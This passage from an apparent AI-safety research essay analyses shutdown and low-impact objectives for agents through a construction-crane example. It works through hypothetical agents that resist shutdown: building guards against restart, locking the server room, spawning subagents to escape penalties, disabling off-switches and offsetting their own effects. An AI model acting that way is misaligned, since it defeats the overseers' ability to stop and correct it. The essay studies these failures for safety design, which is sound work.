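The guards on the building site are precautions of this kind, and the argument works less well against them. The agent can conclude from Descartes's argument that it is on now, but its worry is that somebody will restart it next week. Many precautions, such as deleting a backup, also take little effort and are hard to notice. And after a stop signal, people want the agent off. If they catch it installing locks, they will probably cut its power. Since the agent was trying to get switched off anyway, it loses very little by being caught. Goldstein and Robinson themselves point out that people could respond to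 a power grab by letting the AI shut down at once.

They distinguish permanent from temporary shutdown. An AI that seeks a temporary shutdown might first install cyber defences so that nobody can disable it for good while it is off. They think an AI that seeks permanent shutdown has less reason to entrench itself. It doesn't need to protect its ability to restart, but it still has a reason to stop anyone from restarting it.

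Their paper discusses harm on the way to shutdown more briefly. They write in a footnote that an AI with access to a bomb must not conclude that the best way to end itself is one that also kills a large part of the population. Their main defence is to design the AI's surroundings so that doing what people ask is the easiest way to reach the off-switch. A version of this also applies to an objective that starts at the stop signal. Designers can give the agent a switch that is fast, reliable and always within reach, so that using a bomb would have almost no advantage.

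They are probably too optimistic about subagents. They expect an AI that builds other AIs to face the same risks as human designers, and therefore to give its creations the goal of shutting down too. But an agent whose only goal is to be off doesn't care what its subagents do afterwards, unless they might switch it back on. The commenter on the draft adds that an AI might create versions without the shutdown goal, such as the guard system, precisely because they would help it stay off.

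Some objections to a standing shutdown goal no longer apply if the goal starts only at the stop signal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent that seeks its own shutdown fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. This isn't a problem after a stop signal, when nobody wants more work from the agent. The same paper says that its definition can meet a requirement that shutdown never be harmful if only harmless shutdowns count as safe, but someone still has to specify which shutdowns are harmless.

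### Shutdown as a state with no way out

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study a mathematical version of the idea, without buttons or computing thresholds, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They use AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI's predictions work like probabilities, except that they may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give one possible next observation a weight of 0.60 and the only other possible observation 0.35. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.05 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies on this step, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

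They prove that a reward-maximising agent with such predictions behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where its reward is always 0. Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, because all its options gain equally. Here it can, because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others change.

Suppose the most the agent can earn by staying alive is a reward of 0.6 per step. Death is worth 0, so the agent avoids it. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive is worth −0.4 per step, so the agent prefers death. Martin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some action is worth more than 0. If rewards are negative, it takes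 such a fatal action whenever there is one.

A shutdown objective could make every reward negative after the stop signal, so that the agent would prefer to be off without needing an explicit definition of death. Goldstein and Robinson mention this idea as a way to avoid an AI that cares about the button. But the mathematics treats being off as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, so it rules out the electrician switching the agent back on. A real computer can be switched back on, and if the site agent expects negative rewards whenever it is on and thinks someone may restart it, it has the same reason as before to build guards.

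The model also gives every death the same value. Pressing the off-switch and dropping the beam on the server are both worth 0, so the agent has no reason to choose the switch. Martin and colleagues show that each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, it becomes more confident, relative to the truth, that its surroundings are safe. An agent that kept failing to switch itself off would presumably conclude that its methods didn't work and try stronger ones.

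Like Goldstein and Robinson, Martin and colleagues have a standing goal in mind. They hope an agent built this way would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and call a relatively safe means of self-destruction "a significant design challenge".

### Pressing the button or being off

Conitzer also makes shutdown the agent's primary goal from the start, but looks more closely at what the agent should get credit for. If it gets credit for pressing the button, it may find a way to do so without switching off, and then press it repeatedly or acquire resources to make sure the press has registered. If it gets credit for being off, it may get there some other way, such as by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button.

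The combined goal is clearly better than the plain suspend objective, and it works just as well for an agent that acquires the goal when the stop signal arrives. It excludes the bomb and the disconnected button. If the goal refers only to the moment of switching off, it also removes the agent's reason to guard against a later restart. The agent might still take precautions to make sure the button works, and someone still has to decide which machines the button must stop.

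Conitzer's reason for asking for a quick shutdown is that an agent might spend a long time arranging the world in favour of its shutdown plan and of backup plans. His reasons for "graceful" include the worry that it might release other AI systems to make sure it has succeeded. These demands can pull against each other. Suppose the site agent's score is its chance of staying off, minus 0.001 for every second of delay:

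| Plan | Chance of staying off | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | 0.99 | none | 0.99 |
| Spend an hour building guards | 0.9999 | 3,600 seconds | −2.6001 |
| Start a subagent that builds guards | 0.9999 | 2 seconds | 0.9979 |
| Lower the beam first | 0.99 | 120 seconds | 0.87 |

The penalty stops the agent from building guards itself, but the agent now scores highest by starting a subagent. The penalty also gives the agent a reason to leave the beam in the air. Conitzer's combined goal would remove most of the benefit of the guards, but the agent would still cut the power before lowering the beam.

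Conitzer raises another possibility that applies here. An agent might help other AIs shut down before shutting itself down if it treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will decide, as some theories of rational choice recommend. Helping them would then be a sign that they will help it. Conitzer thinks that wording the goal as shutting down "without outside help from other AIs" might be enough to prevent this.

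A more ordinary difficulty is that a written goal is never the only influence on a language model. Conitzer notes that a model trained to complete every objective it receives might put off shutting down until it has finished its other work. He sketches an informal proof that a standing shutdown goal would catch dangerous AIs in time, assuming, among other things, that an AI able to reach the button will immediately choose to press it. For a shutdown objective that takes over at the stop signal, this assumption is most of what designers are trying to establish.

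Conitzer doesn't define "gracefully". For the building site, designers could add 0.2 points for a beam on the ground, which would make lowering it worth the two minutes. They would then need separate figures for the slab, the lift and anything else under way when the signal comes. He looks to research on agents that change their surroundings as little as possible, which might cover all of these without a list.

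## Can it be told to change the world as little as possible?

The research Conitzer looks to penalises an agent for side effects while it works. After a stop signal there is no work left to weigh against the penalty, so the penalty could serve as the whole objective. The agent would score best when events after the signal go as they would have gone without it:

U_S = −E[d(o_π, o₀)]

Here π is the agent's policy from the signal onwards, its rule for what to do in each situation, and o_π is the outcome of following it. The baseline, o₀, is an imagined course of events that the designers choose for comparison. The distance d is 0 when two outcomes are alike and grows as they become more different. E is the expectation, the average of the possible distances weighted by their probabilities. The formula adapts one in *Low impact*, where the baseline is the outcome of a policy that counts as doing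 nothing.

Defining the distance is hard. If designers define it by the movement of atoms, the penalty could drop to zero once the agent learns that the world is really made of quarks. *Low impact* therefore calls for a distance that carries over from one model of the world to another, and says that this already sounds far from trivial. For the building site, a rough scale of points is enough, because the baseline causes problems before the distance does.

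The minimal-impact objective fixes the worst fault of the suspend objective. Suppose the guards add up to 20 points of difference from a world in which the agent simply stopped. Building them scores −20, cutting the power scores 0, and the agent earns nothing for a slightly better chance of staying off. If an electrician restarts the computer next week, he would also have done so if the agent had simply stopped, so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

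### A baseline in which the beam falls

The simplest baseline is that the agent vanishes at the moment of the signal. Suppose the crane's brake is worn, and the agent estimates a 60% chance that it will fail and drop the beam through the floor below. The difference between a smashed floor and an intact one counts as 10 points, and that between a beam on the ground and one in the air counts as 1. The excavators would go on digging without the agent, so stopping them changes the site by another 3 points.

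| Plan after the signal | Expected distance from the baseline | U_S |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the beam, then cut the power | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 | −6.4 |
| Lower the beam, stop the excavators, then cut the power | 6.4 + 3 = 9.4 | −9.4 |

The agent cuts the power and relies on the brake to hold the beam. If the floor is also smashed in the baseline, a smashed floor adds nothing to the distance from the baseline, while saving the floor counts as a large impact. The objective even gives the agent a reason to leave its own software running on the other machines.

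Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a similar problem with an agent driving a car on a winding road. Because the car would crash if the agent did nothing, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a baseline in which the car keeps following the road, but say this is hard to define independently of the task. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, extend the worry to every task that is dangerous to interrupt suddenly.

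On the building site, the equivalent of following the road would be a baseline in which somebody lowers the beam before the agent vanishes. That would work, but the designers would first have to decide what counts as a good stop for this crane. The objective would then add little beyond an instruction to copy that stop.

They could instead use a snapshot of the site at the moment of the signal. A beam through the floor now counts as 10 points of impact, which is an improvement. But the snapshot also includes wet concrete, so the agent gets a better score if it keeps the slab from setting. Krakovna and colleagues tested a baseline like this in a gridworld, a simple simulated grid. A conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent had to reach a goal square. With two of the three distance measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person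 from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change.

If the baseline goes back further, to a world where the agent never ran, the whole half-built office counts as impact and the objective becomes restoring the site. A baseline a few minutes before the signal would give the agent a reason to undo only its recent effects. Naiff and Goel point out that people often want an agent to undo its short-lived effects. A robot that opens the door to fetch groceries, for example, should close it again. If the baseline is that the agent vanished ten minutes before the signal, when the beam was still on the ground, lowering the beam brings the site closer to the baseline. But the pump had also poured less concrete by then, so the agent would have a reason to scoop some back out. The right interval seems to differ from machine to machine, and somebody who knows the site would have to choose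 it.

### Which failures need a task?

*Low impact* lists several ways an agent could keep its measured impact small and still do something terrible. In most of the examples the agent has a job, such as curing cancer, and the trouble comes from doing the job while making the world match one in which nobody did it. A stopped agent has no job, and if it can reproduce the baseline exactly, it scores the maximum of 0 and has no reason to do anything more elaborate.

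The first failure is stasis, where the agent freezes or steers the world to keep it close to the baseline. It might edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to hold everything else in its expected state. An agent has no reason to do this if it can get a perfect score by cutting the power. But no real agent can get a perfect score if the baseline is a world in which it disappeared at once. If it needs three seconds to save its state, those seconds leave small differences from that world, and a capable agent might leave a machine behind to remove them. The designers can largely avoid this by choosing a baseline the agent can reach, such as the result of using the ordinary power switch. With the snapshot baseline, the agent again has every reason to hold the world still, including by turning away tomorrow's lorry.

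Offsetting means cancelling out the good effects of a job. For example, an agent that cures cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it was. After a stop there is nothing to cancel, unless the designers try to fix the crane problem by adding a reward for lowering the beam. If the reward is 15 points, the agent lowers the beam to collect it, which leaves an expected distance of 6.4 from the baseline. If the agent then breaks the floor itself, the result matches the baseline in the 60% of cases where the brake would have failed and differs by 10 points in the rest. This reduces the expected distance to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent breaks the floor.

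Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in another gridworld. Their agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under several penalties that used continued inaction as the baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, prevented this. It would also protect the floor, because once the beam is safely down, doing nothing leaves the floor intact.

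Chaos can also give every action the same maximum penalty. A butterfly flapping its wings can lead to a hurricane a year later. If the agent disturbs the weather whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason not to cause a hurricane on purpose. A stopped agent with no other goal has no reason to cause one either, but since all its actions are tied, the utility function still doesn't determine what it will do.

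One remedy is to count only effects that the agent can predict. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, so the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think this should count as low impact, because many small things could have changed the result and the AI couldn't have foreseen it. But they worry that this remedy might allow an agent to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt.

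The failure most likely to persist after a stop signal involves two agents that back each other up, a problem Armstrong first noticed. If either agent did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so each concludes that its own work makes almost no difference. Suppose two agents run the building site, each with standing orders to take over if the other disappears, and both receive the stop signal. If the first expects the second to carry on, the offices get finished in its baseline. Working and switching off then both score about 0, so any remnant of the building objective tips the first agent towards working. The second can reason the same way. If each expects the other to switch off, both do, so the result depends on what they expect of each other.

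A single agent could create this situation by starting a backup before the signal. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. They call this a patch for one particular issue and warn that people stop patching when they can no longer think of reasons an idea is unsafe, which may be well before it is safe.

### How three published measures would score the crane

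Armstrong and Levinstein give their AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u is an ordinary goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. With a very large μ the AI does nothing. They fear that as designers reduce μ, the AI might go straight from useless to dangerous with no safe setting in between. This difficulty disappears after a stop, because u drops out and nobody has to balance it against R.

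Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through a noisy environment that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. R then compares predictions about the two worlds across millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R measures the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any combination of values. The idea is that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities.

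For a shutdown objective, designers could move the comparison from the start signal to the stop signal. Suppose the only variable is whether the floor is intact tonight. The probability is 0.4 without the agent and 0.99 if the agent lowers the beam. Lowering the beam therefore gives R = 0.59, while cutting the power and letting it drop gives R = 0, so the measure favours dropping it. If no variable covers the floor, R is 0 in both cases and the measure ignores the beam. The measure might well penalise an agent that blacks out the city to stay off, but in neither case does it favour lowering the beam.

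Relative reachability, the measure Krakovna and colleagues introduced, concerns what the agent could still bring about. Write Reach(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually something in between if the journey takes many steps. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N possible states:

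(1/N) × Σ_y max(Reach(baseline; y) − Reach(now; y), 0).

Suppose the beam can be in only four states: in the air, on the ground, bolted in place or through the floor. Ignore travel time, and assume that the brake is certain to fail. If the agent lowers the beam, it can still bring about all four states. If the beam falls, it can bring about only the last. Since the beam also falls in the baseline, neither plan makes any state less reachable than it is there. Both plans therefore get a penalty of 0, so the agent is allowed to lower the beam but has no reason to.

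Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't supposed to pursue but should remain about equally able to achieve. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i afterwards, and ∅ is doing nothing. They divide this sum by the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, and multiply the result by a weight, λ. Treat each of the four beam states as a goal worth 1 if it is still attainable. Doing nothing leaves one goal attainable and lowering the beam leaves four, so lowering it costs (4 − 1)/1 = 3, times λ. Doing nothing always costs 0.

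Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable so that avoiding shutdown counts against it. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its owners keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't count this. In their gridworlds, an agent that planned ahead with the full penalty avoided disabling its off-switch and passed four other tests. Relative reachability failed the off-switch test, and so did a version of their own method that counted only losses. Krakovna and colleagues got similar results when they used continued inaction as the baseline, but they warn that penalising gains can also hinder desirable change. The beam is an example, because the formula penalises saving the floor much as it penalises escaping shutdown.

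Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure the agent's own abilities, and an agent that switches itself off loses nearly all of them. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. That is sensible before a stop signal, but after one, an agent that only minimizes the penalty would do best to sit idle until somebody else cuts the power. In an earlier forum post, TurnTrout (2018), Turner worked through a small case in which the agent expects, with 95% probability, that a human will try to switch it off. The agent still incurs a penalty of 0.1 for switching itself off, because of the 5% of cases in which it would have stayed on.

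If the agent is certain to be off soon whatever it does, the long-term penalties all become zero. TurnTrout proves that such an agent does nothing, but the proof depends on an extra rule. When the unit for measuring impact falls to zero, this rule gives every action except the null action a penalty that outweighs any possible gain. The rule then replaces the measure of impact, and the agent lets the beam fall.

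The table assumes that the brake is certain to fail and that nobody else is about to cut the power. For Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the comparison starts at the stop signal.

| Measure | Lower the beam | Let the beam fall | Switch off afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein | Costly if a variable covers the floor, otherwise free | Free | Free |
| Relative reachability | Free | Free | Costly |
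| Attainable utility preservation | Costly | Free | Costly |

The measures also treat subagents differently. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's finding that an agent can get round a limit on its own gains by building a subagent, whose abilities don't count as the agent's. The site agent could leave a guard behind in this way. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables describe the world no matter who changes it, so a subagent's changes would count too.

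### Side effects of language-model agents

No published test seems to have used any of these measures as a shutdown objective. The off-switch gridworlds come close, but they test whether the agent disables the switch, and a run ends when the agent is switched off. Scaling up is also a problem. Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between every pair of states, which they say is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

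Nayebi ranks a version of attainable utility preservation fourth among five objectives for a corrigible agent, below obedience, keeping the off-switch working, and honesty. He suggests that designers could measure the penalty for a language model as a distance in its internal representations. He says this works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents working for hours with tools would need richer data. His penalty applies before shutdown, and it is measured against an action that leaves the world exactly as it is, which isn't possible once the beam has started to fall. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tried a related penalty on language-model agents during their tasks and assumed that the baseline action does no harm.

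Most work on language-model agents measures side effects without putting them into an objective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects during evaluation, although some systems block hard-to-reverse actions while the agent is running. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines whether memories of earlier, harmless tasks lead agents to take irreversible actions without asking the user or running a check that would reveal a problem.

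*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses no baseline. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user had authorised. Any other change counted as collateral damage, apart from minor bookkeeping. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series. Such damage occurred in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. When a request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first, it made a change anyway in 38.8% of cases.

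A list of permissions would suit the crane better than a distance in one respect, because the designers could put "lower the beam" on it. But the benchmark checks only the changes an agent makes. An agent that cuts its own power and lets the beam fall has made no unauthorised change, so it would pass this kind of test. Designers would also have to list what the agent must do before it shuts down, and a general measure of impact was supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

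### Does low impact have a simple core?

A better measure of impact might solve all these problems, but whether one exists depends on whether "low impact" means anything apart from what people care about. *Low impact* describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core, which an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training. By contrast, a list of bad effects would be long and complicated, and it would probably miss dangers that arise only when the agent becomes able to affect new things.

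Turner had nearly given up on finding a simple core to impact, but writing as TurnTrout, he argues that there is one. On this view, impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. If an action has a large impact for reasons that don't depend on complicated human values, those reasons are presumably simple and matter to many other goals too. A penalty computed over many goals should then discourage the action without anyone having to list it. Experiments give this some support. Turner and colleagues chose the agent's auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to make it careful. But the experiments used tiny worlds containing a crate, a vase or a person, and the designers had already decided what mattered when they drew them.

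Naiff and Goel take the opposite view, using another example from Armstrong. Suppose an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets in a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of impact has to include some idea of what humans care about. Other proposals leave room for this. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from people, and one of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures uses a set of utility functions meant to cover everything humans may care about.

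A commenter on TurnTrout's post thinks it is hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do something useful. Shutdown probably avoids this conflict for a lone program with nothing under way, because nobody needs the program to be useful once it stops. Cutting the power matches the baseline, and nobody has to specify what matters. But the crane agent still has one useful thing to do, and a value-neutral count of changes can't distinguish saving the floor from damaging it.

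Naiff and Goel hope that impact will be easier to teach an agent than values. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good. Overestimating impact is also less dangerous than underestimating it, because it only makes the agent too cautious. Designers could therefore count an act as impactful if it would be impactful to any human.

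This argument works as long as doing nothing is safe. If an agent in mid-lift overestimates the impact of lowering the beam, it will leave the beam hanging from a worn brake. Agreeing on the size of an impact is also not enough. Everyone on the site would agree that a smashed floor is very different from an intact one, but the agent also needs to know which of the two to treat as normal.

*Low impact* suggests a more modest use for a measure that can't tell good changes from bad ones. The agent could rank the consequences of a plan by size and ask its operators about the largest. Before cutting the power, the site agent would report that the beam may go through the floor, and a person would decide what to do. The measure would only have to identify the beam as important, but somebody would have to answer before the brake gave way.

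## Can it be told to undo what it has done?

A minimal-impact objective that starts at the stop signal gives the agent no reason to put right anything it did earlier. If the building-site agent has dug up the wrong half of a car park, it can switch itself off and leave the hole. A restoration objective would give it credit for filling the hole in. The agent scores best when the world ends up close to a target state, o*:

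U_S = −E[d(o_π, o*)]

The distance d and the average E work as they did for minimal impact, so designers still have to define the distance. They also have to choose the target, and "undo it" could mean at least three things. Suppose the agent started in March on an empty plot and had built one and a half floors when the stop signal came in September.

- The state before the agent started is an empty plot.
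- The state the world would have reached without the agent depends on what the owners would have done instead. If they would have hired a human contractor, there might be two finished floors by now.
- A state with the unfinished work safely wound up has the beam on the ground, the slab finished or cleanly ended, the machines parked, and everything else left standing.

An agent that tries to restore the empty plot has to demolish the building. One that tries to bring about the state the site would be in without the agent has to keep building, because the human contractor would have been further ahead. Of the three options, only winding up the work resembles what people on a building site usually mean by stopping.

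The alignment researcher Paul Christiano seems to have something like winding up in mind in a comment under *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, where he ranks what an AI might do when asked to turn off. The best response is to turn off promptly and "clean up after myself", which includes shutting off other systems. Turning off without cleaning up comes next, and deliberately leaving debris is worse. Christiano is explaining how corrigible behaviour differs from incorrigible behaviour, so he doesn't discuss how much cleaning is enough. When a beam is in the air, though, cleaning up already conflicts with turning off promptly.

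### Plans with the undo step built in

Arbital's abort utility function would reward the agent for safely aborting all its previous plans and actions, with little impact, and then suspending itself with its log files intact. This is closest to winding up the agent's work. It doesn't restore the earlier state, because there were no log files before the agent started. Yudkowsky puts the safe abort in brackets when he describes what a shutdown utility function should achieve: "and possibly safely abort plans in progress".

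Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, explains the difference between shutting down and aborting with an AI whose task is to paint a car pink. The AI starts by making tiny machines that copy themselves and will do the painting. If people press an ordinary shutdown button, the AI suspends itself to disk, but the machines it has already made may go on copying themselves. An AI with an abort button would have designed the machines so that a single instruction, given at any time, would make all of them, copies included, quietly destroy themselves. The car might be left half pink, but that matters much less than machines that keep spreading.

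So the AI needs an undo step for every stage of the plan, and it needs it before that stage begins. Let o_t be the outcome if the agent follows its plan up to time t and then runs the undo step, and let o₀ be the baseline for measuring impact. A plan is abortable if

E[d(o_t, o₀)] ≤ ε for every t,

where ε is the most impact that people will accept. A plan that is harmless when finished can easily fail this condition halfway through.

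On the building site, an abortable plan might use bolts instead of welds, because bolts are easier to remove. The agent could also put boards across the slab's mould every few metres, so that a pour can end at a planned joint. The software on the other five machines would include a routine to park them safely. After the signal, the agent would only have to trigger steps that already exist.

Arbital recommends solving plain shutdown before abort but doesn't explain why abort would be harder. Two reasons seem likely. An abort ends with the agent suspending itself, so it requires a sound suspend objective. An abort also depends on what the agent prepared before the signal. If nobody gave the painting machines a way to destroy themselves, an agent that receives the abort instruction has to find and destroy them, perhaps by building more machines.

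### Taking down the office

Suppose the designers choose the empty plot as their target after all. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the restorer must be able to work without another person's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They wrote these conditions for software agents, but the conditions also apply to the site, where the agent would probably meet none of them.

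A survey from March might record the plot's levels and drains, but probably not every detail of its soil. The agent sold that soil to a farmer, who has spread it on a field. The agent needs the farmer's consent to get it back, unless its objective doesn't require consent. Set concrete can't become wet again, and an injured worker may not fully recover. Other people have also made plans around the building. A future tenant may have given up her old office, and a neighbour may have moved his deliveries to the new access road. Demolition would harm both, although neither did anything the agent's owners regret.

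Waghmare and Sufi distinguish restoring a state from compensating for a change. Compensating means reaching an equivalent state that people accept, at a limited and knowable cost. For example, the agent could buy similar soil. This would work if the distance measure treated one load of soil as equal to another. Otherwise, the agent could always improve its score a little by recovering another bucketful from the field.

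Dismantling also takes time, and the agent has to stay on throughout, which gives it a new reason to resist people. Suppose the half-built office is 100 points away from the empty plot, and each day of demolition reduces that distance by 20 points. If nobody interferes, the agent finishes in five days and scores 0. But there is a 10% chance that somebody, alarmed to see the machines still moving, cuts the power after two days, which leaves the score at −60. The agent could remove this risk by locking the server room, which changes the world by 1 point.

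- Leave the server room open: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−60) = −6
- Lock it first: −1

The agent locks the server room because it can't finish the restoration if it is switched off, which is the same reason the coffee robot disables its off-switch. The owners could keep a second button to stop the demolition, but the designers would then need to give the agent an objective for after that button is pressed, when the office is half demolished. Winding up has the same problem on a much smaller scale, since lowering the beam takes minutes.

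Dangerous materials are harder to deal with than soil. The plot held no solvents in March, so an empty-plot target would in effect order the agent to dispose of them, which is the kind of order Soares and colleagues warn about. If the distance also covered the nearby river, the agent wouldn't pour the solvents there, but it could still dump them anywhere the distance doesn't cover. An undo step prepared in advance works better, because people could have hired a licensed waste firm before the solvents arrived, and the agent would only have to call it.

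### Checking for a way back

An agent or its designers would like to know beforehand whether an action can be undone. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba and colleagues treat this as a planning problem. They call an action undoable if, wherever the agent can take it, some sequence of further actions leads back to exactly the previous state. Their method starts from all the states the action could produce and uses a planner to search for a route back from each. The plan may branch, since the right route can depend on what the agent observes along the way.

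The undo step need not be a simple opposite. In one standard test problem, a plane flies between two cities and uses fuel. To undo the flight, the planner refuels the plane, flies it back and refuels it again. This counts as a complete undo because the model tracks only the plane's location and fuel level. In another problem, switching a satellite instrument off and on again loses its calibration, so the undo plan has to turn the satellite towards a calibration target. The planner took over four minutes to find a plan, which had 20 actions and six observations.

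Daum and colleagues also define a weaker property they consider more relevant in practice. An action is "rectifiable" if the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the previous one. For example, suppose rewinding a film disturbs the counter. The rewinding isn't undoable, because no available action un-rewinds the film. But it is rectifiable, because somebody can reset the counter, and then everything that was true before is true again.

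Rectifying is closer than exact restoration to what people want on a building site. But in these planning problems, a state with extra true facts still counts as "at least as good", because an extra true fact never prevents the agent from reaching its goal. Mud on the public road would be one such fact. To use rectifying in a shutdown objective, designers would have to specify which extra facts make a site worse.

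Daum and colleagues tested 35 planning domains. In nine, a simple check for a single reversing action was enough for every action. In 17, the planner proved that many actions can't be undone from at least some states, though some of those states may never occur. They also used a model of 35 operations on Amazon's cloud service, such as starting a virtual machine. All of them could be undone except one, which creates a group of machines that grows and shrinks automatically. The method can reverse whatever the model's actions can reverse, but it can't detect effects that the model leaves out.

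*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar check to agents that run on language models. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches a hand-written list of what each tool does for a sequence of steps that would undo the change. An exact inverse scores highest, a partial remedy such as cancelling for a fee scores less, and an irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

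Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the airline score rose from 0.351 to 0.462. With the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the shop score fell from 0.383 to 0.173. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the blocked actions might have been worth blocking, though customers often want things that an agent can't undo.

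A rule that allows only reversible actions after a stop signal would help with only some of the work on a construction site. It would let the agent lower the beam, which it can raise again, and block it from finishing the slab, because concrete sets. But the half-finished slab will also set if the agent does nothing, and the rule can't prevent that because it only checks actions.

### Robots that practise putting things back

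A robot can also learn by trial and error to undo what it has done. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other tries to return the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. The second policy was meant to spare researchers from resetting the surroundings after every practice attempt.

The reset policy also acts as a safeguard. Before the robot takes an action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards. In the simplest version, this estimate is the probability of a successful reset. If it falls below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. As the robot gets better at resetting, it can go further from the start. When the reset policy has failed a set number of times, a person has to step in.

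All the experiments were simulated. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve. In a task where an arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched ordinary training while using half as many manual resets. For a running robot near a cliff, it used about a tenth as many and ended up performing better. The method couldn't recover a puck that had left the workspace or a robot that had gone over the cliff, and it learned to avoid some of these states only after entering them.

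This looks promising for the crane. Crane movements repeat, so the agent could practise thousands of times in simulation until it learns from which positions it can put a load down safely. The designers would reward it for reaching a resting state, much as Eysenbach and colleagues rewarded their simulated walkers for standing upright. But an office block is built only once, and the agent would not be allowed to practise demolishing it.

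### Rollback for software agents

Most of the recent work on undoing actions concerns agents that book flights, edit files or run databases. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) comes close to describing an abort button for them. It lists six ways to intervene in a running agent, including rollback, which returns the agent to a saved checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each outside effect that has already happened. The paper describes rollback as the most demanding of the six for the software that runs the agent.

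Restoring a checkpoint can undo changes to files and memory on the agent's own machine, but a booking on an airline's computer remains until a compensating action, such as a cancellation, reverses it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a 2026 system that takes snapshots of local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. Its rollback therefore depends on those actions existing and succeeding.

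Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe the remote part in detail. Their system works in four steps:

1. It records every tool call in a log that survives a crash.
2. It pairs each tool with another that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight".
3. When a call fails, it tries again and then looks for an alternative.
4. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards and runs the paired tools, so that it cancels later steps before the ones they depended on.

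In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. A correct run cancelled the first two. Ordinary agents failed to do this in all three runs, even with recovery instructions in their prompt. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans compensating actions in advance, succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. When Perera and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, no system succeeded in any run. Three runs are too few to draw much from, but they do show that a stronger model doesn't always make an agent better at undoing its actions.

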